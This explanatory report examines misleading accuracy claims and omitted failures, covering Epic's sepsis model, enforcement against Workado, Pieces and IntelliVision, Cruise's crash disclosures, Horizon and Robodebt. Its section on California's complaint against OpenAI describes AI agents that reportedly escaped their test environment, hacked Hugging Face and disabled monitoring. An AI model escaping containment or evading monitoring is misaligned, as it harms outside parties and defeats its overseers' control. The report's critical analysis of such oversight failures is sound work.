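Epic released a new version in 2022, a different kind of model that combines many small decision trees. Epic can adjust it to each hospital using that hospital's past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the new version also addressed the earlier concerns about method. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three hospital sites.

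Wong and Currey's team tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using scores from the months after each system adopted it. To compare the sites, they set each site's alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
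| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before staff recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Correct alarms | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the vendor's reported range held up. The AUROC was just below Epic's range at Michigan, within it at Oregon and above it at the other two sites. The first version, still running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. The new version's AUROC fell only slightly when the researchers counted just the scores from before staff recognised sepsis, so its scores do much more than reflect what doctors already suspected.

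Most alarms were still false because sepsis is uncommon. For Michigan, the formula above uses sensitivity, specificity and prevalence to give a 13% share of correct alarms, which matches the observed share. MetroHealth had better specificity than Oregon but a smaller share of correct alarms, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The study left out some patients whom a hospital would want to identify. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

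All four health systems had also tuned the model on their own patients, so the results don't show how it performs without tuning. The threshold for catching 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alarms or far too few. The alarms may have led staff to order more of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. The rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived, which is some evidence against this. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

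The share of correct alerts also depends on how the evaluator counts them. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and an evaluator can judge each patient once, by the highest score, or judge every score separately. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation*, researchers at Tufts found that the second version had an AUROC of 0.86 by patient but 0.62 by score, and that the share of correct alerts was 14.5% by patient but 4% by score. The figure by patient is the relevant one for a hospital that uses the model to draw up a watch list, but a nurse who has to answer every alert will see a share closer to 4%, unless the hospital silences repeats.

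Epic said that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. The 2021 result no longer describes Epic's current product, though it remains relevant to hospitals that have not switched.

### Three enforcement cases

US authorities have acted against several vendors over accuracy claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, brought two of the three cases below, and the Texas attorney general brought the third.

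| Vendor and product | Claim | Evidence against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98.3% accurate | At best 74.5% accurate on non-academic text, where it caught 53.2% of AI-written text | 20-year FTC order, August 2025 |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital patients' records | "Severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | Texas found the figure "likely inaccurate" | Agreement with Texas, September 2024; no payment |
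| IntelliVision, facial recognition | "Zero gender or racial bias"; among the most accurate on the market | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth; outside the top 100 on one measure | 20-year FTC order, January 2025 |

Workado's figure came from a real test. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built or trained the model behind its detector, but used a free one that two Norwegian students had made for an undergraduate thesis. Sivesind and Winje report in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that this model was 98.2% accurate on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. It also advertised that the detector worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, and that its training had included blog posts and Wikipedia,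 but the students had trained the model on none of these.

The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and posted the results publicly, and the FTC took both of its lower figures from those results. The 53.2% is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it caught. The FTC's announcement of the case wrongly called 53% the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", since accuracy also counts the human-written texts that the detector correctly cleared. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, and half of its texts were human-written, the detector cleared about 96% of the human-written ones. Its main fault was missing AI-written text. That matters a lot to a marketer who wants to know whether a draft will be flagged, and Workado offered the detector for this purpose.

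Even for academic text, the 98% figure would be a poor guide to how often an accusation is right. The students' figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 3.3% of human-written summaries. If ChatGPT had written one summary in ten instead of one in two, people would have written nearly a quarter of the summaries the model flagged.

The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado must also post a description of its evidence within a day of making such a claim. The description would let a buyer see what kind of text the company had tested.

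Pieces advertised only its rate of severe hallucinations, so the figure depended on which errors the company classified as severe. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, the company insisted that the rate was accurate under its own severity classification and pointed out that the industry had no standard one. The second point is fair, but without a standard, hospitals could not know which errors the rate covered. If software makes 100 errors and the vendor considers one severe while a hospital's doctors consider 20 severe, the vendor's rate is too low for that hospital by a factor of 20.

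The company's own error figure also fell a hundredfold. In 2023, Pieces Technologies announced a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", also written as "<.001", after its software had produced a million summaries. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists a later claim of less than 0.001%. The software may have improved, since the chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling rapidly. But the later figure may also have come from adding a percent sign to "<.001", and no public information shows which explanation is right.

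To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The 2023 announcement gives the number of summaries the software had written, but not the number checked for errors.

Texas gave no corrected rate either, so outsiders can't tell whether the claim was wrong or by how much. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to give hospitals accurate information about its products and how far to rely on them. Smarter Technologies later bought the company and built its note-writing software into a new product, as Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution* reports.

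IntelliVision's advertising for its facial recognition software did not match the results of external tests. The company submitted the software to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* notes that the results, which NIST publishes, showed different error rates for men and women and for people born in different regions. In December 2023 the software was not among the 100 best at recognising that two photographs showed the same person. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained it on "millions of faces", but had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

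### Is a figure that is true of its own sample a misreport?

A vendor could reasonably say that it can't test its product on every customer's patients or documents. If it states beside the accuracy figure which sample it tested on, a customer with different patients can expect different results, and a lower score at that customer's site doesn't make the published figure a misreport. If it did, a vendor would have to test its product at every site before it could safely publish a figure.

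This defence fails when the vendor knows that its customers' data differs from the sample and doesn't disclose the sample. Workado's 98.3% was close to correct for research summaries, but it was a half-truth because a marketer reading the advertisement would assume it applied to marketing copy, which the company was selling the detector to check. The claims about blog posts and Wikipedia were false, and they made the half-truth more convincing because they led readers to believe that the detector had been trained on writing like theirs.

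IntelliVision can't use the defence, because the FTC found that it had no test to support its claim about bias. It could have made the subtler argument that "bias" has several meanings. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that the word is open to dispute and declined to fix its meaning. He argued that a company that leaves an ambiguous word undefined must have evidence for every reasonable interpretation of it, and that equal error rates across groups is one of them. This seems right for accuracy claims in general, because the vendor chooses the words and can easily define them, and buyers often can't tell that there is more than one meaning.

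By that standard, the AUROC that Epic reported for its first version was probably misleading to many hospitals. A doctor would expect a model that "predicts" sepsis to do so before anyone has started treating it. Epic's figure didn't show that the model did this, and at Michigan it didn't. Epic has a better defence than Workado, because hospitals with their own specialists could have found out how it had defined sepsis, as the Michigan researchers did. Smaller hospitals probably could not. Nothing suggests that Epic meant to mislead anyone.

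Hospitals have some responsibility too, since each has the records needed to test a model on its own patients. In the 2026 study, the first version ran beside the second at all four sites, scoring patients without alerting anyone. A hospital could run a new model the same way to measure its accuracy on local patients before relying on it.

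## Companies that leave out known failures

A company *omits a known failure* when it leaves out a failure that it knows about and that would change what a reasonable reader believes about its system, even if everything it does say is true. A hospital can check a company's accuracy figure against its own records, but it depends on the company to disclose failures that only the company saw.

Suppose an update to Larkspur, a program that checks moles for cancer, makes it label every mole harmless for two days in 12 clinics. The company that makes Larkspur then writes to all its customers, "The new version is now running in 400 clinics." The sentence is true, but doctors will take it to mean that the update went well. If a doctor in one of the 12 clinics knew about the fault, she would call back the patients she saw on those days.

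A company can legitimately keep its source code and its patients' names private, because this doesn't mislead readers about how well the program works, as leaving out known failures does. It can also keep the method of exploiting a security flaw secret while it is still repairing the flaw. It can usually tell customers that something failed and who was affected without revealing any of this information.

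Failing to look for a fault is also different from leaving out a known one. If nobody at the company noticed that the program was clearing every mole, the letter would still be a misreport, but an honest or careless one. Adding "we found no faults" would make it worse, because doctors would assume that somebody had searched.

It can be hard to tell when a company knows about a fault, because a technician may have seen it while the person who writes to customers has heard nothing. The company arguably knows once the information has reached someone whose job includes passing it on. If only its spokespeople's knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by keeping them ignorant.

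### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her at nearly 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped.

Almost at once, the car moved again. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) attributes this to the car's collision software, which had wrongly registered a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It could have gone as far as 100 feet, but it stopped early because it detected a problem with its motion, which her body was obstructing.

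The dragging was the Cruise car's failure, but a reader who knew only about the first part of the crash could conclude that a human driver had caused it and that the Cruise car had coped as well as it could. Cruise's engineers thought the dragging was serious enough to ask the next day whether the company should take its fleet off the road until they fixed the problem. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against doing so, citing the cars' overall safety record.

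### What Cruise's staff knew

The fullest account of the following days comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to examine its dealings with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with a California regulator and published it.

People working for Cruise saw signs of the dragging almost immediately. Remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One recalled seeing the woman land on the hood and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. At the scene, a contractor found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car stopped, and photographed the trail.

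Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging that night, apart from those photographs and videos. Koopman points out that this kind of finding is easy to misread because the remote operators were contractors, not "employees". He thinks a major fault in Cruise's response was the failure to pass on what the operators had seen.

Cruise's managers spent much of the night dealing with the news coverage. Early stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. The managers had a 14-second video that proved these stories wrong, but it ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Shortly after midnight, the press team drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", which the team did not yet know was false.

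At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise director wrote in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the woman had been underneath, the director said he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed. At 6:45 a.m., the senior leaders considered correcting the company's public statement and decided not to. One person recalled them reasoning that Cruise would lose credibility by editing it. Another employee described the leaders as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

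Cruise's press team kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and several outlets published it. By then the line was false, not just incomplete. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That may be true, but it did not entitle Cruise to mislead reporters once it had chosen to describe the crash to them.

### What each audience learned

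Cruise briefed most of the officials concerned on October 3, and they left with different accounts. The "full video" in the table is a 45-second recording from the car that includes the dragging.

| Audience | What Cruise gave it on October 3 | How it got the full facts |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended around the moment of impact, and the "complete stop" line | *Forbes* reported the dragging on October 6, citing a city politician |
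| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator | The full video, with interruptions, and no mention of the dragging | Cruise uploaded the full video that afternoon, but did not describe the dragging in a crash report until November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which permits driverless cars | Disputed: Cruise staff recall playing the full video, with interruptions, but the DMV says it saw only part | Another agency told it; Cruise supplied the full video on October 13 |
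| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides | A phone call; Cruise says the CPUC declined an offer to see the video | Cruise sent the full video on October 19, after the CPUC asked for information |
| Mayor's office | The full video, with interruptions, and no mention of the dragging | According to a Cruise employee, an adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging |
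| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video, without interruptions | They saw the dragging and discussed it with Cruise at the meeting |

The CPUC later disputed Cruise's version. According to InsideEVs, the commission said that Cruise had originally withheld information about the dragging and had not provided any video of the collision.

In notes from the meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an explanation in case NHTSA asked about it. During the briefing, the video kept freezing because the employee playing it had a poor internet connection at home, and nobody described the part that NHTSA could not see.

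Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report that afternoon. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), the form clearly asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the dragging out again in a second report on October 11. NHTSA already had the video when the first report arrived, but a regulator who relied on the written reports would not have learned about the most important failure.

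On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, accusing the company of failing to disclose the second movement.

### The inquiry's explanation

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It said staff had planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. It blamed poor leadership and coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting the early news stories.

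Some evidence supports this account. Before the NHTSA briefing, the team chose the full video so that nobody could accuse it of "hiding the ball". The company also gave NHTSA the video within hours and played it to the police, which a company with a settled plan to conceal the dragging would be unlikely to do.

But the plan left regulators to find the failure in a silent video that showed nine camera views at once, with the dragging visible in one of them. Once the video had frozen, the staff had no good reason to think that it had made the dragging clear. After the DMV meeting, one senior employee wrote to another that no regulator had "really clued in" to the second movement. Whatever the staff intended that morning, some of them knew by the afternoon that the regulators had missed it, and they did not correct the impression.

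The inquiry also had limits. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and its technical review could not determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV. Smith (2024) notes that GM was also a client of the firm, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that the report presents the most favourable picture possible. That caution applies mainly to its conclusion about intent. The internal messages it quotes damage Cruise, so the firm can't have included them to flatter its client.

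In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This admission is hard to reconcile with a wholly innocent explanation. It does not strictly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, because the charge concerned the written report and Cruise had summarised the finding as covering the spoken briefings. A paralegal had drafted the written report with little supervision, but Koopman notes that the deputy general counsel and the communications director both approved a draft that left out the dragging.

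Cruise's announcement of the inquiry's findings accepted the firm's conclusions but still said that the car "unavoidably struck" the woman. According to Koopman, the engineering report attached to the inquiry found that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. "Unavoidably" would be fair for a human driver, who could not have reacted that fast, but it is a poor description of a computer-driven car, since the industry often cites faster reactions as a reason to trust such cars.

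### The settlements and the end of Cruise's taxis

Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million under the consent order of September 2024 and agreed to report regularly on its operations for at least two years. It had also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Those crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, but the corrections show that the October reports were not the only incomplete ones.

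The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off while a company meets agreed conditions. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions, including a safety compliance programme. Cruise also settled with the CPUC, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. GM reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with the injured woman, according to ArcaMax.

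Cruise had paused its operations nationwide after the suspension. The chief executive and eleven other people left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024, GM announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

Koopman argues that Cruise's poor disclosure, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason it had to stop operating in 2023. This is plausible, given what the DMV accused Cruise of, but it doesn't show that the omission ended the business 14 months later. The DMV had already asked Cruise to scale back in August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine, and Cruise had to recall 950 vehicles after the October crash. GM's commercial reasons for ending the business would also have applied if Cruise had told regulators everything. The omission probably made Cruise's position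 worse, but there is no way to tell whether its taxi business would have survived without it.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

A company can also omit known failures when it gives an assurance instead of describing an event. "We test our models in a sealed environment and monitor them constantly" is a claim about how well the barrier and the monitoring work, even though it includes no figures. An outsider with access could test it by counting how often a model escapes and timing how long the staff take to notice.

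California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, partly over assurances of this kind. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21. The state was already investigating OpenAI when it served the company a subpoena around the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

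The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public its experimental tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. The state says these statements misled customers and the public because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

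The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri described the company's efforts since July as "extensive and transparent", and said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had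 cooperated with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

OpenAI's record of disclosure gives this response some support. The complaint itself relies on an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Pusateri's point about other laboratories also bears on whether the state is treating OpenAI fairly, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true. Someone who knows that all laboratories struggle to control their models could still believe a laboratory that says its own tests are contained.

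The number 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what counted as a loss of control. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that attacks another company might both count. When OpenAI learned of the losses of control matters even more. If it knew of serious ones when it gave its assurances, it left out known failures. If it discovered them later while reviewing old records, the assurances may have been honest when made, but leaving them uncorrected would be misleading.

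The allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs covers two different faults. Ignoring them would mean that the company knew of a failure and did not report it. Missing them would usually be a defence against that charge, as it would be for Larkspur's maker. But the defence is weak for a company that promised constant oversight, because failing to notice an escape is a failure of that oversight.

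### Knowledge, duty and discovery

The evidence of what the company knew is much stronger for Cruise than for OpenAI. Cruise's own messages show that more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed regulators, and Cruise later admitted the criminal charge. California has not yet proved what OpenAI knew when it made each statement.

NHTSA's rules also specifically required Cruise to describe what happened after the crash, so leaving out the dragging was itself a violation. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for creating a public nuisance. These general laws don't list incidents that an AI company must report, so to show that OpenAI misled people, the state will probably have to identify particular assurances and show how they differed from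 the facts.

People working for Cruise were among the first to see the dragging, but the company failed to pass on what they knew. If California is right, OpenAI failed at an earlier step, because it didn't notice that anything had gone wrong until the victim told it.

Outsiders also had a better chance of discovering Cruise's omission. The crash happened on a public street, and a Cruise engineer warned colleagues the next morning that anyone could compare the company's video with one on social media and work out that the car had moved. OpenAI runs its tests on its own computers, where there are no bystanders. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because it was the target, but if an escape harms nobody outside OpenAI, there may be no outside witnesses.

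## Public bodies that vouched for failing systems

When a welfare agency or a prosecutor vouches for a computer system, it can demand money or bring criminal charges based on the system's output. If it is wrong about how well the system performs, people can be billed for debts they don't owe or convicted of crimes they didn't commit. Cruise misled regulators about a crash, but it had no power to fine or prosecute anyone who disputed its account.

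A clinic that doubts one of Larkspur's alarms can order a biopsy, or buy another program if the doubts persist, but people who face an official accusation based on a computer record have no such choice. Their accuser usually holds the error logs, test results and legal advice that could prove the system wrong. The accuser may also treat the record as correct until somebody disproves it, so the accused must explain an error they cannot see.

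This can happen without AI. Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme for calculating welfare debts, were ordinary automation that followed rules people had written. The facial recognition software that UK police use is AI, and its effects are the least direct of these systems because it only suggests possible suspects for officers to check.

### Horizon

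In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system built and maintained by the company now called Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, self-employed people under contract to the Post Office, ran most branches. They regularly counted their cash and stock, and Horizon calculated how much they should have had. If the count was lower, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster pay the difference. In England and Wales it also prosecuted subpostmasters itself for theft and false accounting, so it was the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor.

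Software could create such a shortfall by itself. In 2015, the Dalmellington branch in Scotland sent £8,000 in cash to a smaller outlet. The confirmation screen failed to close, the user pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then showed that £32,000 had arrived, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu found 112 suspected duplicates over the previous five years. Staff had already corrected most of them, but a correction depended on somebody noticing the error and believing the subpostmaster.

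The Post Office knew of faults in Horizon while it was telling courts that the system was reliable. In 2010 its staff met Fujitsu about a bug that had altered the balances of dozens of branches without alerting them. According to the meeting note, disclosure could affect legal cases where branches disputed Horizon's data, and could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". The Post Office's criminal lawyers received a description of the bug three days before the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £74,000. Her defence did not receive it. A jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The bug may not have caused her shortfall, but evidence of it would have undermined the claim that Horizon's record of a shortfall could be trusted.

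The Post Office also denied for years that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. This mattered in court, because if only the people in a branch could alter its accounts, they were more likely to be responsible for a shortfall. In 2014 the accounting firm Deloitte told the Post Office that Fujitsu could add transactions. In January 2015 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked colleagues whether remote access was possible and wrote that she hoped the answer was no. The Post Office was still issuing public denials that summer. Even if Vennells did not know the answer, somebody in the organisation did, so the Post Office had no basis for a flat denial.

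### The presumption that computers work correctly

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997, partly because it believed that most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by mistakes in entering data. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

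There is a good practical argument for the presumption. Criminal cases are full of phone records, bank statements and time-stamped video, and few defendants dispute them. If prosecutors had to call an engineer to vouch for every device, trials would cost more and would seldom be any fairer. A defendant with evidence of a fault can also, in principle, rebut the presumption.

Subpostmasters could rarely get that evidence. Fujitsu kept the log of known errors and the detailed transaction data, and the Post Office decided what to ask for and what to hand over. Defendants needed this data to identify a fault, but if they asked for it before they could identify one, they could seem to be looking for an excuse. Many subpostmasters also recalled Post Office helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having problems, a claim they could not check. In its 2021 judgment quashing 39 convictions,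 including Misra's, the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in unreliable accounts as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise.

The presumption also encourages a mistake about base rates. The Post Office pointed out that Horizon processed huge numbers of transactions and that most branches balanced, but a court needs to know what share of the shortfalls are real. Suppose that in every 10,000 sets of monthly accounts, one shows a large shortfall caused by a bug and another shows a large shortfall caused by theft. Horizon would be wrong about only one set in 10,000, but half of the large shortfalls it displayed would be false. A court should not convict on those odds without independent evidence that money is missing.

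Courts could still presume that a computer works when nobody disputes it, but require anyone relying on a disputed record to disclose the system's known faults, its audit reports and who could alter its data. This narrower rule could keep most of the presumption's convenience. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption.

### What the courts and the inquiry found

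Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants in a civil case against the Post Office. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", and that the version introduced in 2010 was better but did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. He found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He also rejected an analysis by the Post Office's expert that put the chance of a bug affecting a given branch's monthly accounts at a few in a million.

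The judgment established what was wrong with Horizon, but not everything that people at the Post Office had known. The government set up a public inquiry in September 2020 and made it statutory in June 2021. Statutory status lets a chair compel witnesses to testify and organisations to supply documents (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025), a power that subpostmasters had needed when they were on trial.

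The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports he was satisfied that senior and junior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors. This wording covers both lying and carelessness.

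Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report is mostly about the harm people suffered. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports around 1,000 wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015, and cites the inquiry's finding of a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves as a result of what happened to them. Others went to prison or lost comparatively small sums, according to the inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office said that more than £1.2 billion in compensation had gone to 9,100 people.

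The inquiry left the question of who was responsible for later volumes of its report. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, those volumes would be published in September 2026 at the earliest, and even that was very unlikely. The police were waiting for them before recommending any criminal charges.

### Robodebt: a debt made from an average

Robodebt's error was simple enough to work out by hand, unlike Horizon's bugs, which were hidden in complicated software. Australia calculated unemployment benefit by the fortnight, based on what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office had annual totals from employers. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared these totals with the incomes that people had reported, and by 2016 it had automated most of the process. When the figures seemed to differ, the department asked the person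 to explain. If the person did not reply or could not supply the details, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman is out of work for the first half of the year, reports no income and correctly receives the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year without saying when she started.

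| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit allowed on the averaged income | A$50 | Not claimed |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | A$450 | None |

The software would calculate that she had been overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owed A$5,850, when she owed nothing. In many cases the department added a 10% recovery fee, which would have raised her bill to A$6,435.

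Averaging gives the right answer when income is steady. It can also err in the recipient's favour, for instance when it spreads one fortnight's high pay over many fortnights and the average stays below the amount a person may earn without losing benefit. But people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year are likely to have incomes that change during it. A mismatch between annual and fortnightly figures could be a good reason to investigate, but the department treated it as proof of a debt.

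### The advice that stayed inside the departments

In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging in this way was not consistent with the law. Parliament would have had to change the law to allow it. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 said that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the advice had changed, a finding he rejected.

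The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began examining the scheme in January 2017 after receiving many complaints. The Department of Social Services told the Ombudsman's office, in effect, that the scheme as built had resolved the concerns its lawyers had raised earlier. This was untrue, because the scheme still relied on averaging. The Royal Commission found that officials in both departments had misled the Ombudsman.

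In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the scheme's fairness and its letters but accepted that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. Without that condition, the statement would be false. By the same standard, the A$5,850 debt in the example is "accurate" if the only information is an annual total. The departments could still cite the report as independent support, although what they had told the Ombudsman was misleading.

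Some people won appeals. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled that an averaged income could not establish a debt. He made four more similar rulings. The department appealed none of them. An appeal to a higher level would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme, whereas the department could accept each defeat as a single case and keep sending the letters. The tribunal did not publish decisions at Carney's level, so other people with averaged debts could not learn that the argument had succeeded.

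In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was generally unlawful. The department never asked the firm to finalise the advice. The scheme continued for another 15 months, until the government faced a test case in the Federal Court and conceded that the debt in that case had no lawful basis.

### Were there good reasons for Robodebt?

Officials argued that averaging was nothing new, which was partly true because the department had used it for years in some cases. But its staff had usually examined a case first and could get payroll records from the employer, and averaging rarely did harm when a person checked the result. The new scheme removed most of that work, made averaging the usual way of calculating a debt, and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

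They also pointed out that anybody could correct the figures. Recipients do have a duty to report their income, and some had been overpaid. But the department was asking about income from up to six years earlier, and its own website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. It treated people who could not find the old records like those who had no answer. The department was much better placed to find out what people had earned, because it had legal powers to get the records from employers.

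The government's last argument was that it had to protect public money, but that justifies recovering only real debts. The Royal Commission also described how power over recipients' records could discourage complaints. After recipients criticised the scheme in the press, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about them to answer the stories. The Commission called this an abuse of power, a finding he rejected.

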